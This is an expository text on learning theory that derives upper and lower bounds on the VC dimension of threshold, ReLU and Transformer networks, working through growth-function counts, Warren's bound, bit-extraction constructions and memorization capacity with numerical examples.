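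Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, say that listing every pattern is impractical, so they sample patterns instead. They use the convex program to train a small ReLU network on top of a frozen language model, then adjust the network's output weights so that it predicts which of two responses people prefer. Their method performed competitively with Direct Preference Optimization, a common method for training on such preferences, and used as little as 17.6% of the computation. Because the method doesn't update the language model's weights, most of that reduction is not evidence about the sampling.

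## Counting for networks: threshold units and one hidden layer of ReLU units

Each unit in a threshold network is a halfspace whose inputs may be the outputs of other units. On a fixed sample each unit produces a labeling, and the number of labelings the whole network can produce is at most the product of the counts for the individual units. ReLU units need an extra step because they output real numbers instead of labels.

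### The product rule for threshold units

Baum and Haussler number the N units of a network so that each unit reads only the inputs and the outputs of units with lower numbers. The sample fixes everything that unit 1 reads, so unit 1 produces at most Π₁(n) labelings of the n sample points, where Πᵢ is the growth function of unit i. Suppose we choose one of these labelings. Unit 2 reads the inputs and perhaps the output of unit 1, and our choice fixes both at every sample point. Unit 2 therefore also labels n fixed points, and it can do so in at most Π₂(n) ways. Which points it labels depends on the choice for unit 1, but a growth function is a maximum over all sets of n points, so the limit Π₂(n) holds for every choice. Continuing up to the output unit gives

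Π(n) ≤ Π₁(n)·Π₂(n)·…·Π_N(n).

This argument works for any units that output 0 or 1. For halfspaces, we can use the exact count in each factor. In a network with two inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output unit, each of the three units has two inputs, so each contributes a factor of at most 2·Φ(n−1, 2) = n² − n + 2 for n points. For 30 points this factor is 872, so the network produces at most 872³ ≈ 6.6 × 10⁸ labelings, fewer than the 2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 × 10⁹ needed to shatter them. Its VC dimension is therefore at most 29.

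Larger networks call for a closed form. The VC dimension of a halfspace equals its number of weights, including the bias, so the VC dimensions v₁, …, v_N of the units add up to the parameter count W. For n ≥ W, the bound (en/vᵢ)^vᵢ applies to each unit, and Baum and Haussler show that the product of these bounds is at most

(Nen/W)^W.

The fractions vᵢ/W add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the N units, and its entropy is at most log₂N. The product of the vᵢ^vᵢ in the denominator is therefore at least (W/N)^W.

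To bound the VC dimension, set n = 2W·log₂(eN). The bound on the count becomes (eN·2·log₂(eN))^W, and 2ⁿ equals (eN)^(2W). The bound is smaller than 2ⁿ if 2·log₂(eN) < eN, which holds for every N ≥ 2 but not for N = 1. The VC dimension of a network with at least two threshold units is therefore at most 2W·log₂(eN). For the small network above, this gives 54 instead of 29.

A network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 50 units and one output unit has 50·11 + 51 = 601 parameters. If all its units are threshold units, N = 51 and the formula gives a VC dimension of at most 8,552. Applying the inversion lemma to the same closed form with r = eN lowers this bound to 6,578. Using the exact halfspace counts and finding the largest possible n numerically lowers it to about 5,590.

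### Why the logarithm is necessary

The VC dimensions of the separate units add up to W, but the bound for the network is larger by a logarithmic factor. Baum and Haussler did not know whether this factor was necessary, and thought it might not be for the networks and data that occur in practice. Many researchers conjectured that the network's VC dimension was of order W, since it is hard to see how it could exceed the sum of the units' VC dimensions.

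Maass (1994) disproved the conjecture in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*. For every m that is a power of 2, Maass builds a network with two hidden layers and at most 17m² connections that shatters m²·log₂m points. Each point is a triple (p, q, j), with p and q from 1 to m and j from 1 to log₂m. The network receives it as a string of zeros with three ones marking p, q and j.

For a given labeling of these points, the labels that belong to one pair (p, q) form a string of log₂m bits. The network has to look up this string and output its j-th bit. Suppose first that, for each q, different values of p have different strings. Each of the m possible strings then belongs to exactly one p, and the network stores that p as a weight. With m = 4 and some fixed q, let the strings for p = 1, 2, 3, 4 be 10, 00, 11 and 01. The weights for the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 are then 2, 4, 1 and 3.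 To look up p = 3, the first hidden layer uses two units for each stored weight, one to test whether p is at least the weight and another to test whether it is at most the weight. Both units are on only for the weight 3, which is stored for the string 11.

Each stored weight is a whole number from 1 to m, which takes log₂m bits to write down, and all of these bits affect the labeling. The weights can therefore encode more labels than there are weights, by a factor of order log m.

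In general, several values of p may share a string. Maass handles this by splitting the values of p into two halves and writing the strings for each half as the bitwise exclusive-or of a separate pair of tables, each with no repeated strings. We can fill in each pair one p at a time, because after r values of p at most 2r strings are unavailable for the next entry, which is less than m as long as r is less than m/2. Storing the four tables, each for two kinds of comparison, takes 8m² weights. A second hidden layer of 4·log₂m units extracts the bit indexed by j.

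This result concerns growth rates, and the constants in the construction are small. The network has slightly more than 16m² connections, so it shatters a set with more points than it has connections only if log₂m is at least 17, when it has about 275 billion connections or more. The result does not depend on unusual wiring, since Maass shows that ordinary fully connected networks with m inputs, a number of units proportional to m and at least two hidden layers also have VC dimension of order m²·log m, provided that the first hidden layer is wide enough and the second has at least 4·log₂m units.

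One hidden layer is enough if the inputs can be real numbers. *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks*, by Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov, credits this result to a 1993 paper by Akito Sakurai. Sakurai's *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks* bounds the VC dimension of threshold networks with h hidden units between roughly ½·W·log₂h and roughly W·log₂h, a gap of about a factor of two.

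### Why the product rule fails for ReLU units

An active ReLU unit outputs w·x + b, which still depends on its weights. Fixing the hidden units' activation patterns therefore does not fix the output unit's inputs.

Suppose every hidden unit is on at the points 1, 2 and 3 on a line. If they are threshold units, the output unit receives the same list of ones at each point, so it must give all three points the same label. If they are ReLU units, the network's output over these points is a linear function of x, whose sign can change at most once, so the network can produce six labelings instead of two. The output unit has only finitely many labelings for any fixed hidden weights, but infinitely many hidden weights share the same activation pattern, and the product rule does not limit how many labelings they produce in total.

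The bound 2W·log₂(eN) can fail when a network combines threshold units with linear units, which output their weighted sum unchanged. In *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, Koiran and Sontag construct, for every m, such a network with 19m − 13 weights that shatters m² points. It packs m labels into the binary digits of a single number, and a chain of units extracts the digits one at a time by comparing the number with ½, subtracting ½ if the digit is 1, and doubling the result. For m = 1,000, the network has 18,987 weights and 6,997 units and shatters a million points, but the bound would allow only about 540,000.

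Koiran and Sontag extend the quadratic growth to networks built from a single kind of unit, including ReLU units. The chain of units makes these networks deeper as m grows, so the result does not rule out a bound of order W·log W for networks with one hidden layer.

### A count for one hidden layer of ReLU units

Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a network with one input x and two ReLU units without biases, which outputs w₃·max(0, w₁x) + w₄·max(0, w₂x). Where both units are on, the output is (w₁w₃ + w₂w₄)·x. This is a quadratic polynomial in the weights, and they treat it as one, but it depends on the weights only through the products u₁ = w₁w₃ and u₂ = w₂w₄. The output is linear in u₁ and u₂, so a halfspace count applies.

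The same substitution works for any number of inputs and hidden units. Let the network output

c + Σⱼ aⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where j runs over the k hidden units, aⱼ is the output weight of unit j and c is the output bias. The network labels x as 1 if this number is positive.

We first fix the activation patterns. Each hidden unit takes the sample points as input, so it has at most 2·Φ(n−1, d) patterns, and the k units together have at most (2·Φ(n−1, d))^k. Once the patterns are fixed, the on-off value sᵢⱼ of unit j at the sample point xᵢ is a constant, as with a single unit.

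Next we absorb each output weight into the weights of its unit, by setting uⱼ = aⱼwⱼ and tⱼ = aⱼbⱼ. The output at xᵢ becomes

c + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ·(uⱼ·xᵢ + tⱼ),

which is linear in k(d+1) + 1 variables: the d entries of each uⱼ, the k numbers tⱼ, and c. We can also read it as a halfspace with bias c. For each sample point, write down k blocks of d + 1 numbers, with (xᵢ, 1) in block j if unit j is on at xᵢ, and zeros if it is off. This gives a list zᵢ of k(d+1) numbers, and the network labels xᵢ as 1 exactly where the halfspace with weights (u₁, t₁, …, u_k, t_k) and bias c labels zᵢ as 1. There are n such lists, so each choice of patterns allows at most 2·Φ(n−1, k(d+1)) labelings. In total,

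Π(n) ≤ (2·Φ(n−1, d))^k · 2·Φ(n−1, k(d+1)).

This proof uses only the halfspace count. It requires each hidden unit to have a single outgoing weight, because one pair (uⱼ, tⱼ) could not absorb several weights.

### The VC dimension is at most of order kd·log k

The closed form (en/d)^d bounds each of the k hidden factors, and the same formula with k(d+1) in place of d bounds the last factor. The result is a product of k + 1 terms of the form (en/vᵢ)^vᵢ, with exponents that add up to w = kd + k(d+1) = k(2d+1). This is the product that Baum and Haussler simplified, so for n ≥ w

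Π(n) ≤ ((k+1)·en/w)^w,

and the VC dimension is at most 2k(2d+1)·log₂(e(k+1)), which is of order kd·log k. For k ≥ 5, the inversion lemma applies with r = e(k+1) and gives a smaller bound of the same order.

For 10 inputs and 50 ReLU units, w is 1,050. The simple formula gives a VC dimension of at most 14,941, and the inversion lemma gives 11,493. The largest n for which the exact count is at least 2ⁿ is about 8,400, so both closed forms give bounds more than a third higher than the exact count does.

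### Bits for the network with 601 parameters

The table gives the base-2 logarithm of the count for the network with 10 inputs, 50 hidden ReLU units and 601 parameters. The last column gives the count for a network of threshold units with the same layout.

| Sample size n | Hidden patterns, bits | Sign of the output, bits | Total for ReLU units, bits | Total for threshold units, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
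| 10,000 | 5,604 | 3,068 | 8,672 | 6,055 |
| 100,000 | 7,265 | 4,915 | 12,180 | 7,882 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,926 | 6,744 | 15,670 | 9,710 |

With 10,000 points the bound is 8,672 bits out of a possible 10,000. Below about 8,400 points it exceeds n bits, so it excludes no labelings. A tenfold increase in n adds only 1,050·log₂10 ≈ 3,488 bits, because the bound on the number of labelings grows like n^1,050.

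The hidden patterns contribute equally to both totals. The totals differ because the output unit takes 50 fixed numbers per point as input in the threshold network but acts as a halfspace on 550 numbers in the ReLU network.

If the data lie on a lower-dimensional flat, its dimension replaces d in both factors, as it does for a single halfspace. For 10,000 points on a five-dimensional flat, the ReLU network's total drops from 8,672 bits to about 4,970.

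### Where the count is too large

The exponent 1,050 is much larger than the number of parameters because the proof treats some weights as if they were independent. In the real network, wⱼ and bⱼ determine both where unit j is on and what it outputs there. After we fix the patterns, the proof lets uⱼ and tⱼ take any values, including values that contradict the pattern. It therefore covers a larger class of networks, in which one set of weights switches each unit on and a separate set determines its output. With 50 units on 10 inputs, such a network has 1,101 weights. In the real network, we can rescale each unit until its output weight is 1 or −1 (or 0, if the unit has no effect), which leaves 551 real parameters and 50 output weights restricted to these three values.

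We have also counted networks separately when they differ only in the order of their hidden units. Swapping two units together with their output weights leaves the function unchanged, so we need to count only unordered collections of k patterns. When one unit has P patterns, there are C(P+k−1, k) such collections, which is close to P^k/k! if P is much larger than k². For 50 units this reduces the total by log₂(50!), or about 214 bits. At n = 10,000 the total falls from 8,672 to about 8,458 bits, and the bound on the VC dimension falls from about 8,400 to about 8,140.

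### How large the VC dimension really is

Unions of halfspaces give lower bounds on the VC dimension of ReLU networks. *Neural Network Approximation* notes that if unions of k halfspaces shatter a set of points, then networks of k ReLU units shatter it too. For each subset, choose k halfspaces whose union contains exactly the points of that subset. Shift each boundary outward slightly so that points on it count as inside, and add up the ReLU units for the k halfspaces. The sum is positive at the points in the union and zero at the others.

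Blumer and colleagues showed in 1989 that unions of k halfspaces in d dimensions have VC dimension at most of order dk·log k, and asked whether the log k factor was needed. Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa proved in *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (2018) that it is needed for every d ≥ 4. They note that researchers had generally expected the order to be dk, and that several learning theory papers had wrongly assumed it.

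The proof starts from an earlier result about boxes with sides parallel to the axes. In d/2 dimensions there is a family of on the order of dk·log k boxes such that, for any subfamily, there are k points where every box in the subfamily contains at least one of them and no other box contains any. The proof then exchanges the roles of points and boxes. In one dimension, with positive numbers, an interval from x to x′ contains q exactly when x ≤ q and 1/x′ ≤ 1/q. The interval becomes the point (x, 1/x′) in the plane, and q becomes the rectangle with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at (q, 1/q). Doing this in every coordinate turns the boxes into points in d dimensions and the k points into k boxes with a corner at the origin.

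The last step is to replace these boxes with halfspaces. Csikós and colleagues stretch the coordinates until consecutive distinct values in each coordinate differ by a factor of more than d. A box with side lengths b₁, …, b_d then contains the same points of the set as the halfspace x₁/b₁ + … + x_d/b_d ≤ d. For a point inside the box, each term is at most 1, so the sum is at most d. For a point outside, at least one term exceeds d. The union of the k halfspaces therefore contains exactly the chosen points. Since the choice was arbitrary, unions of k halfspaces shatter the whole set.

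Together with the upper bound, this shows that the VC dimension of k ReLU units on d inputs is of order kd·log k for every d ≥ 4. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) also states a lower bound of order W·log W for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but relies on a construction by Bartlett and colleagues that needs at least eight layers. Unions of halfspaces give a proof that works with one hidden layer.

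The logarithm can disappear in low dimensions. For example, the VC dimension is k + 1 when d = 1. For d = 2 and d = 3, *Neural Network Approximation* gives a lower bound of k + 1 but does not determine the exact order. Unions of k halfspaces in the plane have VC dimension exactly 2k + 1, which raises the lower bound for ReLU networks with two or three inputs to 2k + 1.

For 50 units on 10 inputs, the construction with boxes shatters only 288 points, because its constants are small. A more direct construction shatters 500. It places 50 small groups of ten points on a sphere in ten dimensions, far apart from one another, with each group spread evenly around the rim of a small cap. The hyperplane through the ten points of a group cuts off that cap and no other group. A slight tilt can put any chosen subset of the ten on the outer side and the rest on the inner side, because the ten points are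 affinely independent (none is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights). One halfspace per group is then enough to pick out any subset of the 500 points. The VC dimension of the ReLU network with 601 parameters is therefore between 500 and about 8,140.

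## Counting for deeper ReLU networks

In a network with one hidden layer, fixing the activation patterns makes the output linear in a modest number of variables, because each hidden unit has a single outgoing weight, which can be multiplied into its other weights. This no longer works with a second hidden layer. If the units in a chain of three layers are all on, the output for input x is w₃·w₂·w₁·x, plus terms from the biases. This is a polynomial of degree 3 in the weights, and each further layer raises the degree by one.

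We could still make the output linear by introducing a separate variable for every product of weights along a path through the network, but there are too many paths. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units each and one output unit has 550 + 2,550 + 51 = 3,151 parameters, but 27,551 path products. A halfspace count would treat these products as independent, although the 3,151 parameters determine them all. It would also have to treat the first layer's weights as different for each of the 50 units in the second layer, which gives the patterns of that layer a combined exponent of 27,500. A better count has to work directly with the polynomials.

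### Warren's bound

Take m polynomials in q variables. Their *sign vector* at a point records which of them are positive there. In 1968 Hugh Warren bounded the number of sign vectors that can occur as the variables range over all real values. In the slightly improved form that Bartlett and colleagues use, m polynomials of degree at most D in q ≤ m variables have at most

2·(2emD/q)^q

sign vectors.

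A polynomial of degree D in one variable has at most D roots, so m of them have at most mD roots in total, which cut the line into at most mD + 1 intervals. No polynomial changes sign inside an interval. Warren's bound of 4emD is about eleven times larger. With more variables, the roots form curved surfaces, and the proof counts the connected regions between them. The degree enters the bound only through the product mD because a polynomial of degree D can be a product of D linear functions, whose zero set is D hyperplanes, so m such polynomials can cut space as finely as mD hyperplanes.

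At D = 1, the polynomials are linear functions with constant terms, and the exact maximum is Φ(m,q), which is at most (em/q)^q. Warren's bound is 2^(q+1) times larger than (em/q)^q, a difference of q + 1 bits. For one halfspace on 10 inputs and 1,000 points, q is 11 and Warren's bound is 99.4 bits, while the exact count is 78.8 bits. Warren's bound is therefore a poor choice for a single unit or for the first layer of a network. It becomes useful from the second layer on, where many units depend on the same earlier weights.

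### Cutting the weight space layer by layer

The proof by Bartlett and colleagues fixes a sample of n points and divides the space of weight settings into pieces, one layer at a time. Within each piece, every unit's input at every sample point is a single polynomial in the weights. Layer i has kᵢ units, and layers 1 to i have Wᵢ parameters in total. The depth L includes the output layer, so the network with 601 parameters has L = 2.

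1. In the first layer, a unit's input at a sample point is w·x + b, which has degree 1 in the weights. There are n·k₁ such polynomials in W₁ variables. We cut the weight space so that none of them changes sign within a piece. By Warren's bound, this takes at most 2·(2en·k₁/W₁)^W₁ pieces.
2. Inside one piece, each first-layer unit is either on or off at each sample point. Its output there is therefore either zero or its input polynomial. The input of a second-layer unit multiplies these outputs by new weights and adds a bias, so it is a polynomial of degree 2 in W₂ variables.
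3. The n·k₂ polynomials of the second layer cut each existing piece into at most 2·(2en·2k₂/W₂)^W₂ smaller ones. The same step repeats for every hidden layer, with degree i in layer i.
4. In each final piece, the network's output at each sample point is one polynomial of degree L in all W parameters. Warren's bound limits the labelings that a piece can produce.

Multiplying the counts gives

Π(n) ≤ the product over i = 1, …, L of 2·(2en·i·kᵢ/Wᵢ)^Wᵢ, for n ≥ W₁ + … + W_L.

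Here is the calculation for the network with two hidden layers and a million sample points.

| Layer | Polynomials per sample point | Degree | Variables | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 50 | 1 | 550 | 10,404 |
| Second hidden | 50 | 2 | 3,100 | 54,003 |
| Output | 1 | 3 | 3,151 | 38,877 |
| Total | | | 6,801 | 103,284 |

The network therefore produces at most 2^103,284 of the 2^1,000,000 labelings. The exponent of n is 6,801, compared with more than 55,000 if we use path variables.

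The proof overcounts in at least one place. When it cuts a piece, it counts every sign vector the polynomials take over the whole weight space, although many of these vectors may not occur inside that piece. Bounding the first layer with the exact halfspace count instead saves about 1,480 bits in this example.

Like the bound for threshold networks by Baum and Haussler, the product simplifies to a single power. Let S = W₁ + … + W_L and let R be the sum of i·kᵢ over all layers. Then Π(n) is at most 2^L·(2enR/S)^S, and for networks with more than two units the inversion lemma gives

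v ≤ L + S·log₂(4eR·log₂(2eR)).

S is at most LW, and the logarithm is of order log W, so the VC dimension is at most of order LW log W. The pseudodimension has the same bound, because subtracting a constant threshold from the output changes neither the degree nor the variables of any polynomial.

For the network with 3,151 parameters, the formula gives a bound of 95,068. Numerically finding the largest n for which the product is at least 2ⁿ lowers this to about 78,300. For the shallow network with 601 parameters, where a halfspace argument is available, the same numerical method gives about 11,500, which is more than a third larger than the halfspace bound of about 8,400.

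Two earlier bounds were weaker for deep ReLU networks. Goldberg and Jerrum proved a bound of order W² in 1995, and Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir proved one of order WL·log W + WL² in 1998. The WL² term remains in the best bound of this kind for units with pieces of degree two or more. In networks of such units, the degree of the output grows exponentially with depth, so its logarithm adds another factor of L.

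The layered count, like the halfspace count, treats networks as different even when they compute the same function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng and Shen, 2026) removes this redundancy from bounds on a related quantity, the covering number. This is the number of functions needed so that every function in the class lies within a given distance of one of them. As in the count for one hidden layer, accounting for rescaling removes one parameter per hidden unit from the exponent, and accounting for reordering divides the bound by the number of orderings of the units.

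### Weights near the input count more

The sum S counts each weight once for its own layer and once for every later layer, so a first-layer weight counts L times and an output weight counts once. The counts differ because a first-layer weight can change the activation patterns of every layer above it, while an output weight changes none.

Bartlett and colleagues call the ratio S/W the *effective depth*. It lies between 1 and L and can replace L in the bound, which becomes W times the effective depth times a logarithm. With 10 inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 20 units, a network has 3,141 parameters and an effective depth of 2.34. With hidden layers of 20 and 133 units, it has 3,147 parameters but an effective depth of 2.03. The formula bounds the VC dimension by about 102,100 for the first network and 95,900 for the second.

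Once we fix the patterns, the outputs of threshold units are constants, so every weight counts once and S equals W. The bound is then of order W·log U, where U is the number of units. This is the order Baum and Haussler found, and it does not depend on depth.

*On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (2025) studies networks between these two cases. It takes threshold networks with L layers of width p and adds h linear units to each layer. Up to logarithmic factors, the VC dimension is of order max(Lp², L²ph). The first term is roughly the parameter count. The second term is larger once h exceeds p/L, and when h is proportional to p it reaches L²p², the order for ReLU networks. With 10 layers of 100 threshold units, this happens at about 10 linear units per layer for the first crossover. Because the added units are linear, the extra capacity comes from passing real numbers between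 layers.

### A bound from the number of units

The layered count includes a factor of log W that is unnecessary for very narrow networks. We can avoid it by listing in advance every polynomial that could be a unit's input. We order the U units so that each takes inputs only from earlier ones. The units before unit i have at most 2^(i−1) on/off combinations, and each combination gives one polynomial for unit i's input at a sample point. All units together have fewer than 2^U polynomials per sample point, each of degree at most U.

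The signs of these polynomials determine the labeling. Applying Warren's bound once then gives at most 2·(2en·2^U·U/W)^W labelings, and the inversion lemma gives a VC dimension of at most about WU when U is large. Bartlett and colleagues prove this O(WU) bound using a theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum about formulas built from polynomial inequalities.

The bound of order WU is smaller when the network averages fewer than about log W units per layer, and otherwise the bound of order WL·log W is smaller. For the shallow network with 601 parameters and 51 units, the unit-based calculation gives about 39,700, far larger than the other bounds.

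### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

A lower bound requires a network that shatters a large set. Bartlett and colleagues refine *bit extraction*, a technique that packs many labels into the binary digits of one number and that Koiran and Sontag also used.

The points to be shattered are pairs (j, i), where j runs from 1 to M and i from 1 to m. The network receives j and i as one-hot vectors. For any labeling, the weight aⱼ is the number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the labels of (j, 1), …, (j, m). One unit in the first layer computes the weighted sum of the inputs for j, which equals aⱼ. The remaining layers extract the digits of aⱼ and output the i-th.

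A block of five layers extracts r binary digits at once. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts and uses a few ReLU units for each part to test whether the number lies in it. The part containing the number determines its first r digits. The block then multiplies the number by 2^r and subtracts the integer part, which leaves the remaining digits for the next block.

Suppose the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1, so the weight is 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875, and let r = 2. The weight lies in the third quarter of the interval from 0 to 1, so its first two digits are 10. Multiplying it by 4 gives 2.75, and subtracting 2 leaves 0.75, which lies in the fourth quarter, so the next two digits are 11. To output digit i, the last layers compute max(0, digit + indicator − 1) for each position, where the indicator is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere, and add up the results.

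The construction has 3 + 5⌈m/r⌉ layers, where ⌈m/r⌉ is m/r rounded up. With M = 10,000 and m = 10, it shatters 100,000 points for any value of r.

| Digits per block, r | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 10,322 |
| 2 | 28 | 10,332 |
| 5 | 13 | 11,090 |
| 10 | 8 | 31,568 |

The 1998 version extracted one digit at a time and gave a lower bound of order WL. Extracting several at a time shortens the network at little cost in parameters until 2^r becomes large. Choosing r as half of log₂(W/L) makes each stored weight hold on the order of L·log(W/L) digits, and since most of the W parameters store labels, the VC dimension is at least of order

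WL·log(W/L).

Nearly all the weights in this construction are in the first layer, where the upper bound counts them most heavily. The constants still leave a wide gap. For the 13-layer network in the table, the upper bound is between 2 and 3 million, at least about 20 times the 100,000 points the network shatters.

With r = 1, the network has on the order of M + m parameters and m units, and it shatters M·m points. So the bound O(WU) is also tight up to a constant.

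Bartlett and colleagues prove that bit extraction cannot give a lower bound of higher order. The last digit of an m-digit binary number flips 2^m − 1 times as the number runs from 0 to 2^m − 1. As a function of one input, a ReLU network is piecewise linear with at most about (26W/L)^L pieces, so it can read the last digit only if m is at most about L·log₂(26W/L).

Bit extraction also relies on weights of unlimited precision. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32W) weight settings, so the VC dimension is at most 32W at any depth. For the network with 3,151 parameters, this gives 100,832, slightly more than the 95,068 from the layered formula. If the logarithm in the layered formula stays at about 14, 32W is the smaller bound once the effective depth exceeds about 2.3.

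### Where the upper and lower bounds meet

Among all ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, the largest VC dimension lies between constant multiples of WL·log(W/L) and WL·log W. If L is at most W^0.99, the two logarithms differ by at most a factor of 100, so the largest VC dimension is of order WL·log W. If L is proportional to W, the lower bound is of order W², which matches the older upper bound by Goldberg and Jerrum.

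That leaves a narrow range in between, where L is almost proportional to W. For example, if L = W/log₂W, the upper bound is of order W² and the lower bound is smaller by a factor of log W/log log W. For a billion parameters this factor is about 6, but the network would have 33 million layers, far more than any practical network has.

For fully connected networks of width p, W is about p²L and U is about pL. The two upper bounds then combine to the smaller of p²L²·log(pL) and p³L². Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, gives a lower bound of p²L²·log p. Up to constants, the layered bound, p²L²·log(pL), exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 1 + log L/log p, which is 2 when depth equals width. The upper and lower bounds differ in order only when p is large and log L is much larger than log p. As of October 2026, Nagler listed this case as open.

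These statements concern the largest VC dimension over all architectures of a given size, so a particular architecture may have a much smaller one.

### Attention and reused weights

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) extends the layered count to Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A Transformer processes a sequence of T tokens. Each layer uses an operation called attention, which scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one and combines information from those positions according to their scores. The paper analyzes hard attention, which uses only the positions with the highest score.

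The signs of the differences between scores determine which position scores highest, and these differences are polynomials in the weights. The proof therefore adds them to the polynomials that describe the ReLU units and partitions the weight space as before. Comparing all pairs of positions adds on the order of n·W·T³ polynomials per layer. The bound depends on the number of polynomials only through its logarithm, and reusing the same weights at every position adds no variables, so the VC dimension is at most of order WL·log(TW).

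The matching lower bound is of order WL·log(TW/L). In the construction, the input sequence contains every possible string of B labels, where B is log₂(T−1) rounded down, and the weights store the position of the correct string. With T = 1,025, the sequence holds all 1,024 strings of ten labels, so one lookup gives ten labels. Each layer does a lookup and then shifts the stored number to get the next position, much as a ReLU network shifts to the next digits.

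Practical Transformers use softmax attention, which weights positions by exponentials of their scores. The outputs are therefore not polynomials, so Warren's bound does not apply. According to Yang and colleagues, the best known bound for softmax grows like a power of T rather than like log T.

For such functions, a more general theorem can at least show that the VC dimension is finite. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (2026) proves this for networks whose functions belong to an o-minimal structure, a family of sets and functions in which every definable subset of the line is a finite union of points and intervals. The exponential function can belong to such a structure, but sine on the whole real line cannot, because it has infinitely many isolated zeros. This is consistent with the infinite VC dimension of sgn(sin(ax)).

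Reusing weights can also raise the VC dimension well above the number of parameters, even for threshold units. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions*, apply one halfspace repeatedly. At each step, it takes the last d bits of a sequence and appends its output as the next bit. The last bit after a fixed number of steps is the answer. A single step has VC dimension d. Since there are only 2 to a power of order d² different halfspaces on d bits, the VC dimension is at most of order d² for any number of steps. Whether it could reach that order was an open question.

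Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that it does when there are at least d² steps. Each of on the order of d weights stores a row of labels as binary digits. The repeated steps recover the digits from largest to smallest by testing whether the stored number, minus the part already recovered, is at least the next power of 2. The main difficulty is making a single halfspace carry out every operation, including the bookkeeping. Their lower bound is d²/3024², which exceeds d only when d is more than about nine million.

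The usual bound for threshold networks counts each weight once because each weight belongs to one unit. Here every weight affects every step, so it can contribute to the count many times. The result does not narrow the remaining gap for ReLU networks.

### Memorization capacity

An architecture has VC dimension at least n if it can produce every labeling of just one set of n points, and the sets in the bit-extraction proof are highly artificial. *Memorization capacity* is stricter because the architecture must fit every labeling of every set of n points, usually provided no two points are too close together.

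Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, consider n points in a ball of radius 1, at least a distance δ apart, with labels from C classes. For a fixed input dimension, they construct networks of width p and depth L that fit any such data with

p²L²·log p of order n·(log(1/δ) + log C).

Earlier results mostly counted parameters or units, and this one allows a choice between width and depth.

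The construction first projects the points onto a line and stretches the line until neighboring points are at least 2 apart, so that each point has a different whole-number part. It then divides the points into consecutive blocks and stores each block as two long binary numbers, one containing the positions and the other the labels. Finally, it extracts the positions from the stored number, compares them with the input, and outputs the matching position's label.

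Suppose a block contains the positions 5, 9 and 14, with labels 1, 0 and 1. The stored numbers are 0101 1001 1110 and 101. For an input at 9.3, 0101 does not match but 1001 does, so the output is the second label, 0. Extracting several positions in parallel, rather than one after another, makes the network wider and shallower.

If the width is constant and 1/δ and C are at most polynomial in n, the number of parameters is of order √(n·log n). Deep networks can therefore fit arbitrary labels on any well-separated data with far fewer parameters than points, so their large VC dimension does not come only from a few specially chosen points.

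The constants are large, however. For a million points in ten dimensions, at least 0.01 apart and in two classes, the theorem's formulas allow a network of width 22 with 22,513 hidden layers if it extracts one position at a time. That network has about 11.4 million parameters, whereas a network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d, about 2 million. For ten billion points, the deep construction needs about 1.4 billion parameters and the shallow one 20 billion, so depth saves parameters only for very large samples.

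Yang and Yang also use Warren's bound and the layered partition to prove lower bounds. They place a fine grid of about 2/δ points on a line and count the sign patterns that the network's output can have on the grid. As a function of one input, a ReLU network of width p and depth L has at most (p+1)^L linear pieces, so its output can switch between low and high labels only a limited number of times. Each sign pattern can therefore fit only a limited number of data sets, so fitting every data set requires many patterns. The layered count limits how many patterns the network can produce.

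If log(1/δ) and log C are both of order log n, the lower bound requires p²L² to be at least of order n, and the construction achieves this for suitable widths. With two classes, the bounds agree up to a factor of log n. If δ is exponentially small in n, any architecture that fits all such data needs on the order of n parameters, a result that Yang and Yang credit to Siegel. Depth doesn't reduce this order, because even locating a point among such close neighbors takes too many digits.

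The finite number of classes is also essential. If the labels can be any real numbers in an interval, fitting every labeling of n points requires at least n parameters at any depth, because a smooth enough map from fewer than n parameters cannot cover an n-dimensional set of labelings.

### From VC dimension to limits on approximation

An upper bound on the VC dimension also limits how well networks can approximate functions. Divide a cube into a grid of small cells and give each cell a smooth bump that points either up or down. If a network architecture can approximate all the resulting functions with error less than the height of the bumps, the signs of its outputs at the cell centers produce every labeling, so its VC dimension is at least the number of cells. Smoother functions allow only lower bumps on the same grid, so they are easier to approximate.

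For functions on a D-dimensional cube with smoothness s (roughly, s bounded derivatives), Nagler constructs ReLU networks of width p and depth L with error of order (p²L²·log p)^(−s/D). The networks use bit extraction to store the coefficients of local polynomial approximations. Earlier constructions stored each coefficient separately, which took a growing number of digits. Nagler stores only the higher-order differences between coefficients, which need one digit each because the coefficients of a smooth function vary smoothly from cell to cell. The VC bound shows that this order of error is the best possible, even with weights of any size, as long as the depth is at most a fixed power of the width. Closing the gap in the VC bounds would remove that condition.

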